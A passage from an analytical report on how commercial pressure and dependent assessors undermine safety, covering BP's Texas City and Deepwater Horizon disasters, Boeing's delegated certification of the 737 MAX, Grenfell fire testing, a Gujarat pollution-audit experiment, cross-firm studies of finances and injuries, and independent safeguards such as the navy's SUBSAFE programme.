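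Something similar happened at Texas City, where the injury rate improved while the number of times oil, gas or chemicals escaped from the equipment rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three people died in accidents at the site in 2004 alone. BP should have known the difference between the two kinds of safety because, as Human Factors 101 points out, the industry had begun to learn it from earlier accidents, including one at BP's own Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. The British defence ministry made a similar mistake when it came to treat airworthiness as one part of general health and safety.

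BP's pay schemes reinforced the wrong measure. Performance contracts for its refining managers gave the most weight to financial results and cost reduction, and usually less than 20% to health, safety and the environment combined. In the refinery's bonus formula, costs counted for about half and safety for about a tenth. The safety part included measures such as deaths, recorded injuries and vehicle accidents, but nothing on process safety. The bonus therefore gave managers a financial reason to cut costs and prevent falls, but none to replace the chimney. Showing that the bonuses changed anyone's decisions would require comparing many firms, not just studying one refinery.

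### What the Baker Panel asked

At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The panel, which reported in January 2007, was asked to judge how BP managed process safety and what BP's workers believed about it, not to find the cause of the explosion.

The panel's staff and consultants interviewed more than 700 people, inspected the refineries' technical records and surveyed the workforce, including contractors. More than 7,000 people completed the questionnaire, which asked how far they agreed with statements on topics including hazard reporting, managers' commitment, the state of equipment and procedures, training, and whether workers felt able to stop an unsafe job. The questions were specifically about process safety, rather than personal precautions such as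 wearing a hard hat. The panel compared the answers by refinery and by type of job.

Workers at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting had markedly less confidence in process safety than those at Cherry Point and Carson, and managers tended to be more positive than their operators and mechanics. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. It also found that head office had sent the refineries so many separate initiatives that these competed for attention and money, much as Cowan's 900 had. BP's auditors, like the Nimrod team's, concentrated on whether systems complied with the rules and paid too little attention to whether they worked.

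The difference between refineries may reflect the cuts BP ordered in 1999, since BP did not own Cherry Point and Carson until it bought the oil company ARCO in 2000. However, those two refineries had also inherited ARCO's habits and equipment, and five refineries are too few to separate these influences. The panel's survey also took place after the explosion, which must have affected the answers, most of all at Texas City.

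The panel saw nothing to suggest that anyone at BP had acted in bad faith, and could not establish whether the company had ever knowingly withheld money from safety to save costs. But it found that BP had not always given process safety enough resources. These findings are consistent with executives having believed their figures.

### Deepwater Horizon: a failed test that passed

BP had a third chance to learn that a low injury rate does not mean a low risk of explosions. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, were aboard the rig in the Gulf of Mexico to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. That evening, oil and gas burst out of the well. The explosions killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history.

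Hopkins argued in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that BP's organisational structure helped explain the blowout. Its drilling engineers had answered to managers whom the company judged on how quickly and cheaply they drilled. An engineer who wanted another test was asking for time from a manager whose own results would suffer. BP had begun to move its engineers into a separate chain of command only weeks before the blowout, and it set up a powerful central safety division only afterwards. The well was about six weeks behind schedule when it blew out. The presidential commission that investigated the spill reported in 2011 that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely had also saved time and money, and that BP had no adequate system for weighing those savings against the added risk.

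The crew's last good chance to prevent the blowout was a test of whether cement had sealed the bottom of the well. Heavy drilling mud was holding back the oil and gas, and the crew was about to replace it with lighter seawater. They lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether the cement would hold by itself. In a sealed well, the pressure should have stayed at zero. Instead, it rose again each time they released it, eventually to about 1,400 pounds per square inch (97 bar).

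Someone on the rig suggested that the weight of mud higher up was pressing on a rubber seal and producing a false reading, a "bladder effect". The crew repeated the test on a smaller pipe connected to the same well, saw no flow, and decided that the cement had passed. The experts the commission consulted dismissed the bladder effect as a fiction. If the well had been sealed, both pipes would have shown zero pressure.

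Neither BP nor Transocean had a written procedure for interpreting this test, and no regulation required one. Nobody had decided beforehand which readings would count as a failure, so people who expected the cement to hold could explain away a bad reading. NASA's engineers had explained away the Crater calculation in much the same way.

The link between the organisation chart and the misread test is indirect. The men who misread the test worked on the rig and were not the engineers Hopkins was writing about, although BP did not require them to check a strange result with engineers on shore. The commission's chief counsel said in November 2010 that his team had not found a single case of someone consciously putting money before safety. Hopkins's argument doesn't require such a case, because engineers who depend on a cost-conscious manager may stop proposing the tests he would refuse.

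### Nobody to judge, and nothing to see

The Ministry of Defence's losses differed from BP's. By 2004 hardly anyone above the Nimrod team had the training to judge the team's safety case, and the people who had been responsible for challenging it were gone. A better safety statistic would not have helped the ministry much, because the mechanics' records already showed the fuel leaks and it had got rid of the staff who analysed those records.

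Many people at Texas City could see the danger. In late 2004 the refinery's manager hired consultants, the Telos Group, to survey the workforce. They reported in January 2005 that they had never known a site where the thought "I could die today" was so real to the workers. A safety plan that managers discussed in March, days before the explosion, listed as a risk that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. More engineers would have repeated the warnings that operators were already giving BP. Its senior executives had no measure that reflected those warnings, and the measure they did have was improving every year.

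In both organisations the clearest warning came from asking the people who did the work. The RAF's inspectors did this in 1998, eight years before XV230 was lost, and the Telos Group did it two months before the explosion. Neither had proof that an accident was coming. The officers who dismissed the inspectors' warning wanted "substantive evidence", but they could have obtained it by sending an engineer to look at the aircraft.

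## Outside assessors who depend on the firms they assess

Outside assessors do not always catch bad risk analysis. QinetiQ was the Nimrod team's outside assessor, and its representatives approved the team's safety case without reading any of the reports. Other assessors are less independent than their titles suggest because they work for the company they assess, need its fees, or see only the evidence it chooses to show them. A regulator that fixes one of these problems may not fix the others.

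### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

American law lets the FAA authorise qualified people outside the agency to decide whether an aircraft meets the agency's rules. When those people work for the manufacturer, this is called delegated certification. The manufacturer must always show that its design complies. Under delegation, one of its employees can also make the official finding that it does, after doing inspections and tests for the FAA. The FAA remains responsible for safety and issues the final certificate.

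The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years. Before 2005 it appointed the engineers itself, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under new terms set that year, it authorised whole companies, and Boeing could appoint and manage its own representatives, who numbered about 1,500 by 2019. Boeing paid them, and they dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers and advisers. This spared the FAA many routine questions. But a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the change had removed an important check, because engineers under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

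The FAA was supposed to keep risky and novel items for itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The items it first kept and later delegated included safety documents about MCAS. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 24 engineers, one for every 60 or so Boeing representatives, and only six of them were senior.

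Several representatives knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction to MCAS, and one had questioned its repeated activation, but none of them told the FAA.

### The survey of November 2016

Four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing asked the employees who represented the FAA whether they had faced undue pressure. More than 520 answered, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Among respondents, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both Boeing's expert and the FAA's representative.

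The House committee sometimes says that the 39% experienced undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived potential pressure. The survey does not show how many people gave in to pressure. If Boeing had about 1,500 representatives at the time, roughly a third took part, and those with a grievance may have been the most likely to respond. Even if nobody else perceived potential pressure, about 200 representatives did, or about one in seven.

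Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed to Congress that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. This is not very reassuring if more than a quarter were afraid to report it. Boeing's chief engineer added that the company trained managers in how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response to the survey and agreed with it.

### When the FAA overruled its own specialists

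Replacing Boeing's representatives with government employees would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. The House committee described three disputes:

- **The 787's batteries.** An FAA engineer proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who judged the batteries acceptable without one. After the battery fires of 2013, the FAA required a steel container.
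- **The MAX's rudder cable.** Fragments from a disintegrating engine could cut the cable that moves the rudder. In 1989 engine debris had severed a DC-10's hydraulic lines, and the aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. The FAA told Boeing in 1997 that new engines on the 737 would mean reviewing its controls again. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, recommended against accepting the MAX's design, but managers accepted it.
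- **The 787's lightning protection.** Boeing removed copper foil that helped to keep lightning from igniting fuel in the wings, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before it had approval. The FAA office that supervised Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later.

The battery dispute is the only one in which the specialist clearly turned out to be right. Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who can be too cautious. But in the rudder dispute, the House committee found that managers had not given a substantive and persuasive answer to the experts' concerns.

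The lightning dispute shows how a company can put pressure on a regulator without employing anyone there. Once Boeing had built the wings, the FAA's refusal to approve them would have cost the company millions of dollars and delayed deliveries. One FAA official thought Boeing had created this pressure deliberately. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with building the wings before approval, because manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk as long as they don't deliver it unapproved.

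### Why regulators delegate

Aviation regulators around the world delegate some of their work to manufacturers, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products better than any government office could. A regulator that did everything itself would need far more specialists and would probably have to recruit many of them from the manufacturers. It would still depend on the manufacturers' data.

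Delegation also coincided with a large improvement in safety. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Only one passenger died in an American airline accident from 2010 to 2018. Roll Call's *House committee* reports that Republican members of the House committee objected that its Democratic staff had started from the conclusion that the system was broken, and pointed out that none of the nonpartisan reviews had found it fundamentally broken. The committee's Democratic chairman, Peter DeFazio, did not plan to scrap delegation either.

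The safety record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation catches mistakes in new designs, because many of the aircraft flying in those years were older models and airlines had also improved in other ways. The FAA grounded both new Boeing airliners that the House committee examined under the 2005 programme, the 787 and the MAX. But both aircraft came from one company, and the committee did not investigate how delegation worked at other manufacturers.

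The Boeing case therefore supports the narrower criticism that the FAA delegated more and more of the work on a novel system to people whose careers Boeing controlled, without keeping enough engineers of its own to notice a mistake.

### Testing laboratories that need customers

An assessor with its own staff can still depend for income on the companies it assesses. Smith's *A disaster waiting to happen* recounts the fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, on 14 June 2017. The fire spread up the outside of the building through cladding and insulation that contractors had added in a recent refurbishment. Manufacturers had used fire tests and certificates to sell these materials.

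According to Apps in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25*, the Building Research Establishment (BRE) carried out key fire tests on two of the insulation products, made by Kingspan and Celotex. BRE was a government body until ministers privatised it in 1997. It then continued to advise the government while earning money by testing products for their manufacturers.

In the most important of these tests, technicians build a section of wall several storeys high, light a fire at the bottom and measure how quickly the heat climbs. The result applies only to the exact combination of materials tested. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) describes two tests of walls containing RS5000, Celotex's insulation. The first wall failed in early 2014. Celotex added fire-resistant boards at critical points in the second, which passed that May. BRE's test report did not mention the boards,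 and the inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit.

A wall containing Kingspan's K15 insulation passed a test in 2005, and for years the company used this result to sell K15 for tall buildings in general. During that time it changed the product, and walls containing the new version performed very badly in tests in 2007 and 2008.

Manufacturers paid other organisations for certificates based on claims like these, and builders relied on the certificates. The British Board of Agrément certified K15 and the cladding panel Reynobond 55 PE, and Local Authority Building Control certified K15 and RS5000. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry said such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool" by the time of the refurbishment. It criticised the British Board of Agrément for accommodating customers instead of insisting on its own checks.

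The inquiry found that senior BRE staff had advised customers on how to pass its tests, and that BRE had sometimes prioritised keeping customers over rigour. According to Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*, the inquiry said that privatisation had exposed BRE to "unscrupulous product manufacturers". The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* went further, describing BRE as utterly corrupted by commercialisation.

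Privatisation cannot explain all of BRE's poor work on external walls, because the inquiry traced it back to 1991, when BRE still belonged to the government. Some manufacturers also set out to deceive the people checking their products, and a careless public laboratory might have missed the deception too. But BRE's dependence on customers gave it a reason not to look harder.

### An experiment with 473 factories

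We can't know what BRE would have done in the Grenfell tests if someone else had chosen and paid it. But in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a similar change in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards that limited an audit team to 15 factories, made audit firms give up a client after three years, and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

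The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For two years, 233 of them, chosen at random, came under a new system and 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
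- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. When the engineers rechecked, they found that 59% were over it. For nearly three-quarters of the factories, auditors had reported readings just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

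Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false passes. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

The factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate is sensitive to a few extreme readings under the old system, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped them.

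Every factory in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show what paying auditors from a central fund would achieve by itself. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected some parts not to work on their own. Factories that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones, even if a central fund paid the fee. A factory could also bribe its auditor if nobody rechecked the readings.

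The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker. Reported pollution jumped in the new system just as the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. But the bonus began for every auditor in the new system at the same time, so something else may have caused the jump.

### Honest assessors with selected evidence

Better incentives do not help an assessor who never sees the important evidence. Arconic sold its Reynobond 55 PE cladding both as flat panels fixed with rivets and as folded panels called cassettes. Its own tests had shown that the cassettes behaved far worse in a fire. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, Arconic concealed this, and the British Board of Agrément's certificate did not distinguish between the two. The builders at Grenfell used cassettes. The Board should have pressed Arconic harder for its test results, but even a rigorous assessor could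 have approved the panel after seeing only the tests on the riveted version.

A company does not need to falsify anything to mislead an assessor in this way. Suppose a product fails half of its tests. If the manufacturer runs five tests and shows the assessor only the best result, the chance that it has at least one pass to show is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The assessor can examine that test in detail, find nothing wrong with it and approve the product. The assessor would need to know about the other four tests to judge the result properly.

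Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. The engineers who did the rechecks arrived unannounced.

Evidence can also fail to reach assessors without anyone planning to withhold it. Boeing's representatives passed on only what the rules required. Within the FAA, test pilots in Seattle learned that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful because the change affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the staff responsible for pilot training.

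### When an approval means something

An approval is informative only if the assessor would probably have refused an unsafe system. The results from Gujarat give a rough idea of how much the reliability of a pass can vary. Under the old system, auditors passed 84.5% of readings, but rechecks found only 55.7% within the limits. Even if the auditors never failed a compliant reading, a reading they passed had at most a 66% chance of being within the limit (55.7 ÷ 84.5). Under the new system, auditors passed 66.9% and rechecks found 61.5% within the limits, so that chance could be as high as 92%.

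The experiment and the cases suggest what to look for in an outside assessment:

- Someone other than the company chooses the assessor, and the company cannot dismiss an assessor who gives bad news.
- The fee covers the work and does not depend on a favourable result.
- Independent people repeat a random sample of the work, and assessors lose money or their licence if they were wrong.
- The assessor sees failed tests as well as successful ones, can order new tests, and can speak to engineers without going through their managers.
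- The assessor has enough time and expertise to understand the answers.
- A refusal has consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories, so they had reason to fear an honest report.

The experiment tested the first three together. The evidence that access and expertise matter comes mainly from investigations of failures, which cannot show how often assessors who lack them still get the answer right.

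Pollution is also unusually easy to recheck, because a second team can sample the same chimney ten days later. No one can measure a one-in-a-billion crash rate that way. To check an estimate of how likely a rare disaster is, a second team has to repeat the tests and question the assumptions behind the estimate, which it can do only if the company shares its tests and assumptions.

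## Whether commercial pressure causes the damage: evidence across firms

Governments order inquiries after disasters, so the disaster reports are almost entirely about organisations where something went badly wrong. Other organisations may have faced the same pressure without an accident.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 1,000 firms do similar dangerous work, that 900 of them have a cost-cutting programme, and that six suffer a disaster over ten years:

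| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with a cost-cutting programme | 6 | 894 | 900 |
| Firms without one | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Investigators find cost-cutting in all six disasters. But 900 of the 1,000 firms cut costs, so even if cost-cutting had no effect on risk, the chance that all six disasters would happen at firms that cut costs is about 0.9⁶, or 53%. If only 300 firms had cut costs, the chance would be about 0.3⁶, or less than 1 in 1,000, and the same findings would be strong evidence. Investigators can't tell these situations apart unless they know how many of the firms without a disaster also cut costs.

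Investigators also know which fault turned out to be fatal. They can search years of files for warnings about it, such as the Boeing engineer's question about a single sensor, and ignore warnings about faults that never hurt anyone. If engineers on a project raise 500 concerns, the inquiry may quote one, but the manager had to pick it out of all 500 without knowing which fault would be fatal.

Some documents are convincing evidence on their own. Boeing's 2013 minutes, for example, show that the cost of training and certification influenced how the company described MCAS. But researchers have to compare many firms to learn whether those under more commercial pressure generally have more accidents.

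### Firms that are short of money

Airline accidents are hard to conceal, so the records are fairly complete. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids confusing cause and effect, since an accident can itself reduce profits. She also adjusted for the number and length of flights, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety.

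When the margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, airlines had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% fewer accidents to very slightly more. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. The link between profit and safety therefore can't be entirely due to some airlines having good managers who make them both profitable and safe.

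The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. She suggested that the largest might have had easier access to money, or FAA inspectors might have held them to a stricter standard. She also found no rise in accident risk after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes and left airlines to compete.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries across most of the American economy, using 43,721 annual workplace records from 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's debt, equal to about 22% of its assets, was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. A firm's future debt was unrelated to its current injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

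Heavily indebted firms may differ from others in many ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a temporary tax cut encouraged companies to bring home foreign profits.
- In 2007 and 2008 lenders stopped renewing loans, which hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due.
- Oil prices rose and fell sharply, changing how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

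The results broadly agreed, although the oil comparison covered only 19 companies. They implied that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Filer and Golbe had earlier found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, but their sample was small and they did not control for lasting differences between firms. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports Cohn and Wardlaw with evidence that workplace safety worsened when firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs.

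This research is mostly about firms that lack money, not firms that have started to give commercial goals more weight. Boeing, by contrast, was paying out billions to shareholders while it developed the MAX. Studies of financial targets and executive pay come closer to measuring a change in what a company rewards.

### Targets and stock options

Stock-market analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and managers dislike falling just short. A company that meets or just beats the forecast is more likely than others to have cut spending to do so. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at such companies with injuries at those that missed the forecast or beat it by a wide margin.

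Caskey and Ozel used 35,350 annual workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to their article reprinted by Metroforensics (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at other firms (OHS Insider, *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*). The difference was about 12%, and between 5% and 15% after Caskey and Ozel adjusted for other firm characteristics. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

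Pollution follows a similar pattern. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes 2022 research in which American firms released 15% more toxins when their earnings were close to estimates than when they were well above or below them.

A comparable finding for airlines complicates Rose's. In a study of 133 American carriers from 1990 to 2007, as described by Brigham Young University, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. Each 10% of distance from the target was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. If that is right, a manager who can still just reach the target may be more dangerous than one who has already missed it by a long way. This effect need not involve a conscious decision to trade safety for profit, which also fits Vaughan's account of NASA.

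Stock options give executives the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. An executive gains if the share price rises and loses little if it collapses, which makes risky decisions more attractive. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options went on to have more product recalls. According to Public Citizen, the companies came from two industries regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. According to a press account quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%.

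The link was weaker when the chief executive had founded the company or led it for a long time. None of these studies compares chief executives from engineering with those from finance, so they cannot settle which kind should have run Boeing.

Recalls are an awkward measure of safety because a company that looks hard for faults and recalls its products promptly will have a worse record than one that ignores complaints. Stock options might also affect only how much risk an executive accepts, without making the company's engineers any worse at estimating it.

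### Profit-seeking owners with better records

Evidence from American nuclear reactors suggests that the pursuit of profit does not by itself make an organisation dangerous. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with the unsold ones before and after the sales, and found that safety had improved at the sold reactors.

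The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. This happened even though the reactors were generating much more electricity, which created more opportunities for something to go wrong. The individual estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

Hausman (2014) offered an explanation in an article about the research. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a lot of profit whenever it shuts down. The utilities had weaker reasons to avoid shutdowns because regulators set their prices to cover their costs. Better maintenance could therefore increase both output and safety.

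The improvement is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant before 2008, or when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a response. Neither side found that the sales had made reactors less safe, which is still evidence against the simple claim that commercial pressure reduces safety.

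Private-equity buyouts are a harder test, because these investors have a reputation for ruthless cost-cutting and usually borrow heavily to buy companies. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) examines buyouts of American listed companies between 1997 and 2007. It compares 395 workplaces with others of similar size in the same industries, over the four years before and after each buyout.

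Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the comparison group, starting in the second year. Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, so the fall was probably not just a change in reporting. Most of the job losses were at safer workplaces, so the firms did not just cut dangerous jobs. Injuries did not fall at companies that were already private before the buyout, although that sample was small.

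Two of these economists had earlier found that debt made workplaces more dangerous. That is compatible with the fall in injuries after buyouts, because injuries fell less when the buyout added more debt, though this estimate is imprecise. Other changes seem to have outweighed the effect of the debt. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information about operations and monitored managers more closely. Some owners had expected profits to fall for the first two years, and one former private-equity executive said that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". People in the industry have an interest in giving this account, but it fits the finding that injuries fell most at companies that had been followed by many analysts and owned by shareholders who traded often.

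Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at firms with more analyst coverage. Those firms invested more in safety and were more likely to include it in the chief executive's contract. Analysts may do some good by asking about accidents, but their forecasts do harm when managers are desperate to meet them.

### From sprained backs to explosions

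Most of these results concern everyday injuries. Cohn and colleagues reproduce figures for American private-sector injuries in 2014 that led to at least one day off work. Sprains, strains and tears made up 37% of these injuries, while fires and explosions caused 0.1%. The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was falling before the refinery exploded, so it would have counted as a success in a study of injuries.

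Minor events are more informative when they have the same causes as major ones. Rose argued that they probably do at airlines, where a maintenance error might kill everyone on board or only damage a wing. She combined fatal and non-fatal accidents partly for that reason, and partly because the airlines she studied averaged only one fatal accident every six years. An unplanned shutdown may also be some evidence of how well a company runs a reactor, but a worker's fall on a wet floor is much weaker evidence of whether a refinery's gauges work.

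Catastrophes are usually too rare for researchers to learn much by counting them. Suppose researchers follow 100 reactors for ten years, half owned by competitive companies and half by regulated ones, and competition doubles a reactor's annual chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. They should expect 0.05 meltdowns in the regulated group and 0.1 in the competitive group. They have an 86% chance of seeing none, in which case competition will look harmless. Hausman acknowledged that she could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

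The estimated effects are also modest. If earnings pressure explains the whole 12% difference between Caskey and Ozel's groups, it accounts for 12 of every 112 injuries at firms that just met the forecast, or about one in nine. Commercial pressure could have a much larger effect on rare disasters, but these studies don't show that it does.

Injury totals are even weaker evidence about risk analysis. Injuries can rise because managers knowingly accept more danger or because they no longer recognise it, and the totals look the same either way. To tell these apart, researchers would need risk estimates that firms made before the outcome was known, and would have to compare their accuracy at firms under different amounts of pressure. The pollution experiment in Gujarat did check assessors' reports against independent measurements, but it tested how honestly they reported pollution they could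 measure, not how well they could predict rare events.

### When commercial pressure is likely to do harm

The findings conflict less if the effect of commercial pressure depends on the setting, including who pays for a failure. A reactor's owner loses revenue during a shutdown. Injuries also seem to be expensive, since Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the injury rate went with a 6.1% fall in a firm's value. Companies that want profit therefore have a reason to prevent both. But a nuclear catastrophe would cost the public far more than the owner, whose liability the law limits, so Hausman considered the owner's incentives inadequate.

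Safety improvements that take two years to work can benefit owners who keep a company for several years, but they don't help a manager meet this quarter's forecast. Someone who neglects a rare hazard will probably have been promoted or have retired before it causes harm.

Outside inspection can protect safety when the company's own incentives are weak. Hausman thought her result depended on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some support for this, finding that American reactors with longer licensing reviews later reported fewer safety events. Those reactors may also have differed in other ways, but the relationship held when the analysis controlled for many such differences. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that the effect of electricity-market reforms on how reliably reactors ran varied widely across countries, with the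 clearest gains in the United States and Canada.

Research on debt and cash flow suggests that a shortage of money makes the danger worse. But a rich organisation can create a shortage in one department by setting it a budget it can't meet. The Ministry of Defence did this when it deducted savings from budgets before anyone had achieved them, and BP did something similar when it told its refineries to cut fixed costs by a quarter. Studies that measure only a parent company's finances would miss this pressure.

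Rare disasters combine several of the conditions that make commercial pressure more damaging. Other people bear most of the loss. The failure may not appear for years, whereas a reactor's owner starts losing money on the day of a shutdown. An inspector can also easily overlook a hazard that has never caused an accident. Managers at Texas City kept the old chimney in use despite repeated releases. Commercial pressure therefore probably weakens disaster prevention more than it weakens the prevention of everyday injuries, but this is an inference from the conditions, and no study here tests it directly.

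## Structural safeguards and their record

After most of these disasters, reformers recommended an independent check by engineers or inspectors who could stop a project and had no stake in its schedule. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), the political scientist Larry Heimann asked how far NASA's organisation had contributed to the loss of the shuttle. He built on Martin Landau's work on redundancy, the use of overlapping checks in government. Reviewers can mistakenly approve an unsafe launch or stop a safe one. Giving more people a veto makes unsafe launches rarer, but it also stops more safe ones.

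### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose that three reviewers must all approve a launch, and that each wrongly approves 10% of unsafe launches. If their mistakes are independent, the share of unsafe launches that all three approve is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's mistakes come from something they share, such as a deadline or a misleading graph. On 5% of unsafe launches, all three are wrong together. On the other 95%, each is wrong about 5.3% of the time, independently of the others. The share that gets through is

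0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

That is 50 times as many, although each reviewer is exactly as good as before.

If each reviewer also stops 10% of safe launches, again independently, the three together stop 1 − 0.9³, or about 27% of them. Most would probably go ahead once someone answered the reviewer's question, but delays are expensive.

Adding reviewers who share the same pressure stops too many safe launches for the protection it provides. Ten such reviewers would still approve about 5% of unsafe launches and stop 65% of safe ones. Two fully independent reviewers would approve only 1% of unsafe launches and stop 19% of safe ones.

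In practice, nobody is fully independent. The organisation being checked pays for all of these safeguards, so their independence depends on separate budgets and reporting lines inside it:

| Safeguard | What it can do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE, US Navy | Keep a submarine in port until its crew has fixed serious defects | The navy |
| NASA's technical authority | Refuse exceptions to technical requirements | NASA, outside the project's budget |
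| NASA Engineering and Safety Center | Test and analyse a problem for itself, but not stop a launch | NASA headquarters |
| Military Aviation Authority, Britain | Set the rules for military flying, audit units and withdraw approvals | The Ministry of Defence |
| BP's safety and operational risk division | Intervene in operations and stop them | BP |
| Boeing's product and services safety organisation | Review all aspects of product safety | Boeing |

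### The navy's submarine programme

The US Navy created SUBSAFE after the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The programme covers only keeping water out of the hull and making sure the crew can recover from flooding. Every new submarine needs a SUBSAFE certificate before it enters service, and the navy must maintain that certification for as long as the submarine operates.

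Duryea, a rear admiral, described the programme as a separation of powers. A programme manager builds and maintains the submarines, an independent technical authority sets the requirements, and an independent safety authority checks compliance. The manager can choose between designs the technical authority accepts, but cannot overrule it to save money. Duryea said the navy checks so much because "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice", and because cost and schedule pressures are great.

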